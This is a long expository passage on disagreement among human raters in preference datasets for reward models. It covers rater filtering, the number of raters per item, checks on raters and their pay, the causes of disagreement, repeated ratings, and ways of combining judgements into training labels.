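Keeping only the three closest of five judgements removes much of the disagreement between raters. If raters chose between only two options, at least three of any five would always match, so the remaining judgements would be unanimous even if everyone had chosen at random. With more levels on the scale, some disagreement remains, but the rule still reduces it.

NVIDIA used the same filtering for its later dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, which the researchers attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. A companion set of preferences on the earlier HelpSteer2 data, filtered the same way, reaches 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives only 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using the scores of the three to five raters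 on each pair, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair. The two HelpSteer2 figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 0.389 concerns differences between scores and the 0.878 concerns direct choices. But the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that the higher figures show how far the raters themselves agreed.

The filtered data may still be better for training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the designated better answer in 88.8% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test, against 66.1% for the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. The newer data also contained answers from stronger models, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstanding of the task, and they chose the two-point limit as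 a compromise. It keeps answers with mild disagreement and discards those on which raters were furthest apart, which are the most likely to be contested.

### How many raters for each item

The classic remedy for careless raters is to collect several judgements per item and take the majority. How well this works depends on why the raters disagree. In the table, the first case has a correct answer, which each rater finds 75% of the time, independently of the others. The second case has no correct answer, and 60% of the population prefers A while 40% prefers B.

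| Raters per item | Majority is correct | Majority picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% |
| 7 | 93% | 71% |

Adding raters helps quickly in the first case. In the second, it takes about 40 raters before the majority picks A nine times in ten. If two of three raters prefer B, none of them has made a mistake, and the developer has simply happened to draw more raters from the smaller group. Even when the majority picks A, the label doesn't show that 40% of people prefer B.

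Three votes barely help distinguish these cases. The votes split two to one on 56% of items in the first case and 72% in the second. On the other 28% of items in the second case, all three raters agree by chance, so those items look settled.

The calculations for the first case also assume that raters err independently, which they often don't. Stiennon and colleagues gained five points from using three raters, but the raters in the earlier study who preferred copied sentences all made the same error, so a majority vote repeated it. Voting is no better at resolving differences in standards. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that, in simulations of people outlining objects in images, the agreement score improves little beyond six to eight raters and drops when two groups of similar size follow different conventions.

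Rating an item a second time also means rating one fewer new item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rankings of systems are more stable when each document is rated once than when half as many documents are each rated twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours new items when the budget is large enough, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

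Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They simulated comparisons of two models using seven real datasets and found that, at a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 judgements per item could make the outcome more reproducible than collecting fewer judgements on more items.

The two findings are compatible if they concern different targets. According to the news site The Decoder's report on *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, measures based on the majority vote need many items with few raters, while capturing the spread of opinion takes fewer items and many more raters. The usual three to five raters per item are often too few. These studies are about evaluating models, and they don't establish the best split between items and raters for training a reward model. But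 the same distinction should apply. A developer who only wants to know which response wins on average can buy more pairs, but learning how people divide on a pair takes more than one vote.

A developer can also assign more raters to some items than to others. HelpSteer2 started with three raters per sample and added two when the first three differed widely on helpfulness. The average was 3.41 raters, so about a fifth of the samples must have received the extra two. Adding raters where people disagree is a sound idea, although HelpSteer2 used the extra ratings to find three that agreed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests setting the number of raters in advance, with more for items predicted to divide people and fewer for items predicted to produce consensus. Its predictions correlate moderately with how much raters actually vary, but they are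 worst on items where raters take opposite sides, and they often underestimate the disagreement there. Some of the larger panels should therefore go to items chosen at random, since the first few ratings and the predictions will both miss some of the disagreement.

### Checking and paying raters

Screening happens only once, and a rater who passes may later get tired or learn that nobody checks the work. The usual check is to have an expert judge some of the same items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. In the paper's model, a rater judges a share of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest, and the company wants to estimate that share.

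When careful people, experts included, split 60 to 40 on each pair, a fully careful rater matches the expert on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of pairs. A rater who flips a coin matches on 50%, so comparing raters with an expert barely distinguishes the two. On pairs that split people 90 to 10, the figures are 82% and 50%, which makes careless raters much easier to detect. Using real preference data, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 items per rater on three of four datasets, because so many of the pairs are close calls. If a rater judges 1,000 items a week, the expert might have to redo a few hundred of them, and the company could just as well have hired the expert to do the rating.

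Their alternative is to show raters some items twice and see how often they repeat their judgements. This doesn't depend on whether a rater shares anyone else's taste. If a careful rater gives the same judgement 95% of the time, one who is careful on only 80% of items would do so 86% of the time. By a standard calculation, telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 110 repeated items. Expert checks would take about 440 items, even if every pair were as clear as a 90-to-10 split.

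Checking whether raters repeat their own choices has a weakness: it assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will repeat every choice. Swapping the order of the answers exposes raters who always pick the first, but not those who always pick the longer. Careful raters also sometimes change their answers, as the physicians' second ratings of risk showed, so a rater's repeat rate is only meaningful when compared with other raters' rates on the same items.

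Fine-grained feedback also lets researchers check raters by planting error marks known to be false. In a Google study of translation, raters reviewed existing error marks, to which the researchers had added a few false ones. According to Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept around 80% of them. Differences in taste can hardly explain why those raters kept so many.

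Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of basing pay on such checks: a fixed bonus for raters who pass a threshold, and pay that rises in proportion to the rate of agreement. Under both schemes the company does worse than if it could observe care directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more items. With $n$ items checked, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and as $1/n$ for proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the first shortfall to about 44% of its size and the second to 25%. A bonus gives raters little reason to go far beyond the threshold, whereas proportional pay rewards every improvement.

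This is theory, and it assumes that raters weigh money against effort and dislike risk. The rates don't show which scheme is better at a particular number of checks. In my reading of the incentives, what raters have to agree with matters more than the form of the contract.

Raters who earn more by matching an expert have a reason to guess what the expert would choose, so the resulting agreement is not evidence of what the raters prefer. Paying raters for making the same choice when they see a comparison again avoids this problem, but it also rewards simple habits such as always picking the longer answer.

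### What to record

A developer can manage most of these problems by keeping the right data, but the winning label alone is enough for few of them.

Each judgement should carry a code for the person who made it. Without one, nobody can tell whether the minority votes on a hundred items came from a hundred people or from the same five. The codes also matter for estimating how certain a result is, because a strict rater is strict on every item, so that person's ratings are not independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that tracking raters across items increases the budget needed to reach a significant result. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings.

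The code should also identify the company that supplied the rater. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI mostly called one answer clearly better, while those from Translated more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their raters differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

Every individual judgement also belongs in the record, including those that a filter later removes. An average of zero can mean that raters slightly preferred different answers, but the average alone does not show this. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly deliveries, of which the first are used to calibrate the work and lose the largest share of data to quality problems. The judgements discarded from these early batches should be kept too, because they show how raters understood the instructions before they received any corrections.

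Finally, raters should judge some items twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first answer. The developer has to plan these repeats while the project is running, since raters who have moved on to other work can't supply them later.

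## Finding out why raters disagree

With every judgement on record, a code for each rater and some items judged twice, a developer can look into why a vote split. Take a pair from MultiPref, one of the datasets mentioned above. Someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer runs to 356 words and the other to 53. If two of four raters prefer the long answer and two the short one, at least four things could have happened:

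- Someone made a mistake, perhaps by not reading the long answer to the end, and would change the judgement if a colleague pointed this out.
- The raters had no firm view and might have chosen differently an hour later.
- They read the criterion differently. One took "helpful" to mean thorough, another took it to mean quick to use.
- They understood the task in the same way but have settled, opposite preferences about length.

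The recorded votes look the same whatever the cause of the disagreement, but the remedies differ. Extra raters will outvote a rater who made a mistake. They will also show which way people lean when nobody has a firm view, though a lean of 52 to 48 may not be worth training on. If raters read the criterion differently, the developer needs to rewrite it, because more votes under the same instructions would only show how many people hold each reading. If people want different things, the disagreement isn't an error, and someone has to decide whose preference the policy should follow.

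### What contested pairs have in common

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read pairs of responses on which raters had disagreed and noted what seemed to cause the disagreement. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had filtered out.

They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about the better answer and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Contested pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, which fits the low kappas given earlier (0.268 and 0.389). Pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers are rarer, at 11% and 15%.

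The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten kinds, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What divided the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | length | 38% | 44% |
| | format | 20% | 32% |
| | taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
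| | technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| | refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| | one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An open prompt such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a request to imitate database software, can have more than one reasonable answer. One answer describes the software in the first person, and another shows a command prompt and waits for input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than rater error.

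The last row of the table counts errors in the answers, such as an invented fact, not errors by the raters. A rater who chose an answer with an invented fact may have missed it by mistake, or may have noticed it and preferred that answer for its clear layout. Raters can also overlook something in pairs that the researchers filed under length. So the table does not show that raters' mistakes explain only 14% or 24% of disagreement.

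A second reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues coded only contested pairs. Two answers usually differ in length or layout even when every rater prefers the same one, so without the same coding for uncontested pairs it is hard to know how often length caused the disagreement. The raters also did not explain their choices to the researchers. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. That agreement is respectable, since a match required the same full set of causes, but the coding of individual pairs remains open to dispute.

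The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, and disputes over safety appeared in 16% of its contested pairs and in none of those from HelpSteer2. Even with these reservations, the examples make it hard to blame most disagreement on carelessness, because careful raters can still disagree about whether 53 words about necklaces are better than 356.

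### The case for noise

Someone who defends the standard method can accept all of these examples and still treat most disagreement as noise, because mistakes alone can make split votes common. Suppose every pair has a better answer that all raters can recognise, but each rater independently picks the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time. Four raters would then split on 34% of pairs, and three raters on 27%.

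Mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the low agreement in MultiPref, because in a simple two-way choice raters would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time to bring kappa down to 0.27. Raters could also disagree this much without making mistakes, if many pairs are close and people waver between them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters repeat their own earlier choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. We would expect this rate if, on every comparison, people had an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other each time they judged it ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$).

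Participants repeated 34 of the 46 preferences they had called strong and 17 of the 29 they had called slight. With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The overall 68% also counts a switch to a tie as a failure to repeat the choice, so fewer than 32% of the choices were reversed. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, where they should know best what they want. If a preference doesn't last three days, a policy trained to respect it may not please even the person who expressed it.

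Treating disagreement as noise is also practical, because a developer can average the ratings without having to find out anything about the raters. The early results described above suggest that this works fairly well on average.

### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some ratings express a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

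For evidence on chatbots, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers on a scale up to 100. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted them by what seemed to lie behind the difference:

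- In 25 cases, they thought the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting.
- In 14, the rater seemed to form a view on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.
- In four, the rater probably misread something. A model that merely repeated the user's question back received 47 and 1.
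- In one, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These cases show that such reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers included only repeats on which a rater had been inconsistent. The sorting is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could have a meaningful preference about small talk and then classified all 18 small-talk cases as showing no preference.

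To estimate how common inconsistency is, they used a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. With a threshold of 0.9, they found 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, of which 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. An appendix reports a rate of 55% among about 44,000 pairs at the same threshold. The larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to rate differently.

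They also used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. It contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7, which produced only seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of these pairs to be equivalent, and on those, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. But raters scored the first request 15 points higher on average, so as a group they may have seen a difference that the researchers had not.

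### Does it matter if the inconsistent raters stay in?

Random inconsistency should largely cancel out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in *PluriHarms* does not, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the other half. If so, averaging over all raters gives lower harm scores than averaging over only the more consistent ones.

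But here they measured consistency without repeat ratings. For each rater, they compared how much scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. On this measure, a rater who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about self-harm will look inconsistent, while one who scores nearly all of them at 95, and harmless prompts near 0, will look consistent and strict. So the link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from how they defined inconsistency.

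They report that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the 18.6% figure adds the results of two opposite filters.

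Keeping any half of the raters would reverse some close verdicts, and the researchers do not report how many a random half would reverse. They also did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model. The finding is a good reason to collect repeat ratings, but it does not yet justify dropping raters.

### The case for information

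In *PluriHarms*, predictions of harm scores improve when they are tailored to the individual, so disagreement between raters is not only chance. Part of that gain could come from some raters being stricter about everything, but general strictness cannot explain why education and experience of toxic content also affected how people judged particular kinds of prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predicted how inconsistent a rater was. This is compatible with the *PluriHarms* result, because a person's background can affect what they find harmful without affecting how consistently they judge it.

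If a developer keeps votes that reflect only raters' indecision, training can still find the average, but it needs more data. More data doesn't help when the developer treats a minority's settled view as noise, because it only makes the model more likely to disregard that view.

Training and expertise do not always remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health prompts on eight criteria, each on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, practising on examples and discussing their disagreements. Even so, their intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

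The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where ratings were about 0.60 points from their average, and least about ADHD, at 0.46. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since psychiatrists have the most reason to be careful in the most serious cases.

Interviews after the ratings suggested that the three psychiatrists had different professional approaches. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. The second asked whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by making the person close the chat. The third gave great weight to cultural context and to how little a chatbot knows about the person's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of the three ratings does not represent the clinical judgement of any of the psychiatrists.

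The study included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common each approach is. Their explanations, given afterwards, may also be tidier than their actual judgements, and they did not rate the same answers twice. But the study gives good reason to think that some disagreement comes from different views of how the work should be done. A longer training session or a larger panel would probably not remove that disagreement.

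### Asking the same rater twice

Both cases depend on how much of the disagreement would remain if each rater always gave the same answer to the same pair, which developers seldom measure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to estimate this by comparing the rate at which two raters disagree on a pair with the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier judgement.

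In the earlier example, 70% of votes on a pair go to answer A and 30% to B, so two raters chosen at random disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time. If every rater has a 70% chance of picking A each time they are asked, one rater asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time. If instead 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B, nobody ever changes their answer.

Most real cases will fall in between. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular rater picks A, and $\bar{p}$ its average over all raters. Then

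$$\underbrace{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{two raters}} - \underbrace{\text{average of } 2p(1-p)}_{\text{one rater, twice}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

The right-hand side is zero if all raters have the same leaning, and it grows as their leanings move apart. The gap between the two rates therefore measures the settled part of the disagreement. The table applies this to four populations that would all produce the same 70/30 vote.

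| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater asked twice disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| Half pick A 95% of the time, half 45% | 42% | 29.5% |
| 40% always pick A, the rest have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% |

A developer who collects one anonymous vote per person sees only the 70/30 split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such votes show the average leaning but not which of these populations produced it. No statistical method can distinguish the populations from this data, even with a million more votes of the same kind.

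Repeated ratings distinguish most of the rows, but the two in the middle look almost the same. In one, raters have real preferences of varying strength, while in the other, most have no preference and the form forces them to choose. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to let raters mark a tie or decline to answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated ratings and this option each provide information the other doesn't, and that a developer needs both.

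The test assumes that the two different raters judge the item independently, without having discussed it. It also assumes that one rater's two answers are independent of each other, apart from that person's stable leaning. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more settled than they are, while raters who change their minds for good reason between sessions will look as if they waver. Finally, raters with no preference must guess evenly, because any fixed habit would look like a settled preference.

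So far, Saravanan and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data that they built to meet these assumptions. Each simulated pair called for averaging the votes, catering to different people, or asking for more information. With 512 single votes per pair, a rule that used only those votes did little better than guessing. Adding both repeats and the option to abstain made it reliable.

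Real projects will rarely have enough repeats to judge a single pair. With 20 repeats, a disagreement rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer can pool many pairs, such as all questions about medical advice or all requests for poems, and average both rates to find the average gap for that group. With 500 repeats in a group, the margin falls to about 4 points. The pooled gap shows how much of the group's disagreement is settled on average, but not which pairs have settled disagreement.

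The test needs several raters for each pair and repeat judgments from each rater, and the studies above each provide only one of these. Zhang and colleagues have several raters per pair but report no repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has repeats, but each participant judged answers to their own questions, so there is no second person to compare with. These data therefore don't support claims that most disagreement is noise or that most of it is preference.

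### When raters read a criterion differently

Asking raters to judge the same items again cannot show whether they disagree because they read the instructions differently or because they have different tastes. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each will repeat their own judgements consistently while disagreeing with the other.

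Two psychiatrists, for example, applied different standards when rating whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required the answer to remind users outright that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

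Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion was -0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement. A difference in how high the psychiatrists rate overall can make alpha negative, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If one person gives every answer a 2 and another gives every answer a 4, their ratings of any one answer always differ, while two ratings drawn from the whole dataset sometimes come from the same person and match. The intraclass correlation on the same criterion was slightly positive.

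Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a conflict of values about what an AI system should do in mental health care. A vague criterion could also explain at least part of it. One way to find out would be to ask the psychiatrists two separate questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it should. They would probably agree on the first. If they then disagreed on the second, their preferences would differ, and no change in wording would remove that difference.

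Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three other ways to check whether raters interpret a criterion differently. The most direct is to interview raters and ask them to explain in their own words what the criterion means and how they applied it to a few items. The researchers suggest 10 to 20 interviews for a thorough study.

Another way is to check whether the criteria correlate similarly for different raters. The correlation between scores for empathy and for clarity about limits was 0.901 for one psychiatrist, as if they were almost one criterion, but only 0.397 for another. It was 0.051 for the psychiatrist who gave nearly everything a 2 on limits, though that figure is weak evidence because scores that hardly vary cannot correlate with much.

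The last method, differential item functioning, comes from educational testing. The developer matches people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and checks whether they still differ on one criterion or item. If they do, that item probably means something different to each group. The method needs many ratings and some idea of which groups to compare, so it suits large datasets better than a panel of three raters.

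### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with mistakes, because careless raters contradict themselves and make settled disagreement look like wavering. After that, the checks go from cheap to expensive:

1. Look for mistakes, using items with a definite answer along with the planted errors and swapped answer orders described earlier. Correct or remove judgements only where there is evidence that the rater got something wrong. Disagreeing with the majority is not such evidence.

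2. Let raters declare a tie or say that they cannot judge, as recommended earlier.

3. Repeat some items with the same raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. The developer should choose the repeats at random before any votes come in. Items picked because the first raters split will include some that split by chance, and using those same votes in the comparison will exaggerate the settled part.

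4. Compare the two disagreement rates for each kind of item. If raters disagree with themselves nearly as often as with each other, most of the disagreement is wavering, and more votes will at least show which way people lean. A large gap means that something stable divides them. A few items with the same meaning in different words can show whether judgements that survive an exact repeat depend on the phrasing.

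5. Where the gap is large, find out whether raters read the criterion in the same way. Interview a few from each side, rewrite the criterion with examples, and collect new judgements from people who have not seen the old version. If the gap shrinks, the wording was probably at fault. The developer should also ask the new raters whether they agree with the definition, since people can apply a rule consistently while thinking it is the wrong one.

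6. Treat what remains as a provisional estimate of settled preference. Some of it may still be a shared habit, such as favouring long answers without reading them. Reading times and the raters' own explanations can help to separate that from a considered wish for detail.

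## Combining several judgements into training labels

The usual loss takes one winner per pair, even when a developer knows roughly why raters disagree. Suppose five raters each compare the same four pairs of answers. In the first two pairs, A is correct and B contains an error. In the other two, both answers are correct, but A is long and B is short. Raters 1 to 3 like long answers, rater 4 has a settled preference for short ones, and rater 5 guesses without reading.

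| Pair | Difference | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has an error | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B has an error | A | A | A | A | B |
| 3 | A is longer | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A is longer | A | A | A | B | B |

Pairs 2 and 3 both received four votes to one, but the odd vote is a careless guess on pair 2 and a real preference on pair 3. The developer sees only the letters, and the common methods turn them into these labels:

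| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A | A | A |
| Dropping 3–2 votes | A | A | A | none |
| Every judgement as its own example | 5 A | 4 A, 1 B | 4 A, 1 B | 3 A, 2 B |
| Soft label (share for A) | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Weighting raters by reliability | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A sixth method, keeping rater identity, leaves the first table as it is.

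### Majority votes, dropped pairs and corrected labels

Majority vote works well when a rater makes a mistake, as rater 5 did on pair 2, because the other raters outvote the error. But it discards the margin of each vote and everything rater 4 said about length. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to prefer long answers over short ones as strongly as it prefers correct answers over wrong ones.

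Here, dropping contested pairs removes pair 4 and keeps pair 3, even though raters face the same choice in both and the pairs differ only in how rater 5 happened to guess. Dropping contested pairs makes sense when raters are undecided or interpret an unclear criterion differently, because any label would then be arbitrary.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a similar instability. They had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers, with two students per pair. The students judged in two ways, once by choosing the better answer and saying how much better it was, and once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. For choices, dropping the 13% of items on which the two students were furthest apart raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. For scores, dropping 10% raised it from 0.48 to 0.70. As with NVIDIA's filtering, some rise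 was almost guaranteed because the dropped items were the ones with the most disagreement.

The same students judged the same material in both formats, yet the two sets of contested items overlapped by only 0.25, where identical sets would score 1 and chance alone would give at least 0.11. Many of the items the filter discarded would not have been contested in the other format, so it is risky to treat "contested" as a fixed property of an item, at least with two raters.

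Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a theoretical reason for dropping close pairs. Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose the winning answer. A single vote enters the loss as if $p$ were 1. In their derivation, the squared error this causes is proportional to

$$\text{Var}(p) + (E(p) - 1)^2$$

which is just the average of $(1-p)^2$. A 60/40 pair contributes 0.16 and a 90/10 pair 0.01. "Consistent" in the title therefore means that the pairs are all about equally clear-cut, which is different from raters agreeing with one another.

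Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so $p$ is unknown. Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the data, use the gap between its scores for the two responses as a stand-in, and drop the pairs with small gaps. To check this method, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the original human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

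The gap tracks how doubtful a label is, but 12 verdicts from one model only measure how consistent that model is. GPT-4 might prefer the long answer all 12 times on a pair that divides people. The filter also ignores the direction of the gap, so it keeps a pair even when the reward model firmly contradicts the rater. Lin and colleagues report better policies from three open models, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

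Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest cleaning effort among these studies in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathering 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million. People verified a small part of the data. For the rest, software kept or relabelled pairs largely according to whether reward models and AI evaluators agreed with the existing label. In a trial on 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, whereas adding checked pairs brought steady gains. Adding the pairs that had failed the checks, with their labels reversed, helped further.

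A smaller experiment suggests what the checking corrected. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks, and the outcome depended on what the people doing the checking had to work with:

| What the checkers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

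Batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the first gain may only reflect that variation. Most of the improvement came when people could look things up, which suggests that many of the labels were mistakes that evidence could correct.

This is good evidence for correcting errors, but weaker evidence about raters who want different things. AI models produced many of the original labels, and most of the seven benchmarks used for the final models test whether a model picks the answer designated as better. One of these benchmarks, RM-Bench, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. On those pairs, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. Cleaner data may have made the new model rely less on style. But the amount of data also changed, so the comparison can't show that conflicting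 preferences caused the earlier model's weakness.

### Keeping the split in the label

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the training data by using each judgement as its own example. Pair 4 then becomes three examples that favour A and two that favour B. Their total loss is exactly five times the loss for a soft label of 60%, so the same gap between the scores of A and B minimises both. That gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, by the same calculation as for the 70/30 vote, whereas training on a majority label keeps widening it. The two methods differ only in weight, since a pair with five separate judgements counts five times. If a project collects extra votes where raters disagree, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, using separate examples would give its most disputed items the most weight.

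Either method works when raters waver, and also when they have settled differences, if the developer wants to teach the model what share of people takes each side. Both methods discard the record of who cast which vote. They also treat rater 5's guess on pair 2 the same as rater 4's preference on pair 3, which is another reason to deal with careless judgements first.

A small panel gives only a rough estimate of the share of raters who prefer one response to another. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating this share for one pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take up to 97 votes, so they prefer filtering. Training probably requires fewer votes per pair, because errors in the shares partly cancel out across many similar pairs.

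In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three classification tasks. They trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained models and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. Accuracy is how often the prediction matches the majority label. KL divergence measures how far the predicted share of raters choosing each label is from the actual share, so lower is better.

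| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| How polite is this text? | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| What does this ambiguous image show? | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Only the first change in accuracy was statistically significant, but all three reductions in KL divergence were. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

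Soft labels thus did not measurably worsen performance against the majority label, and they brought predictions closer to the distribution of raters' answers. The classifiers were still poor at identifying which items raters disagree on. On the sentence task, the correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and the raters' rose from 0.13 to only 0.28. None of the tasks used preference pairs or trained a language model to write, so the result may not fully apply to those settings.

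In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. Raters gave different scores on a five-point scale in 85% of cases. The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings: all ratings, the majority rating, only unanimous ratings, the first rater's rating, and the rounded average. They then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did.

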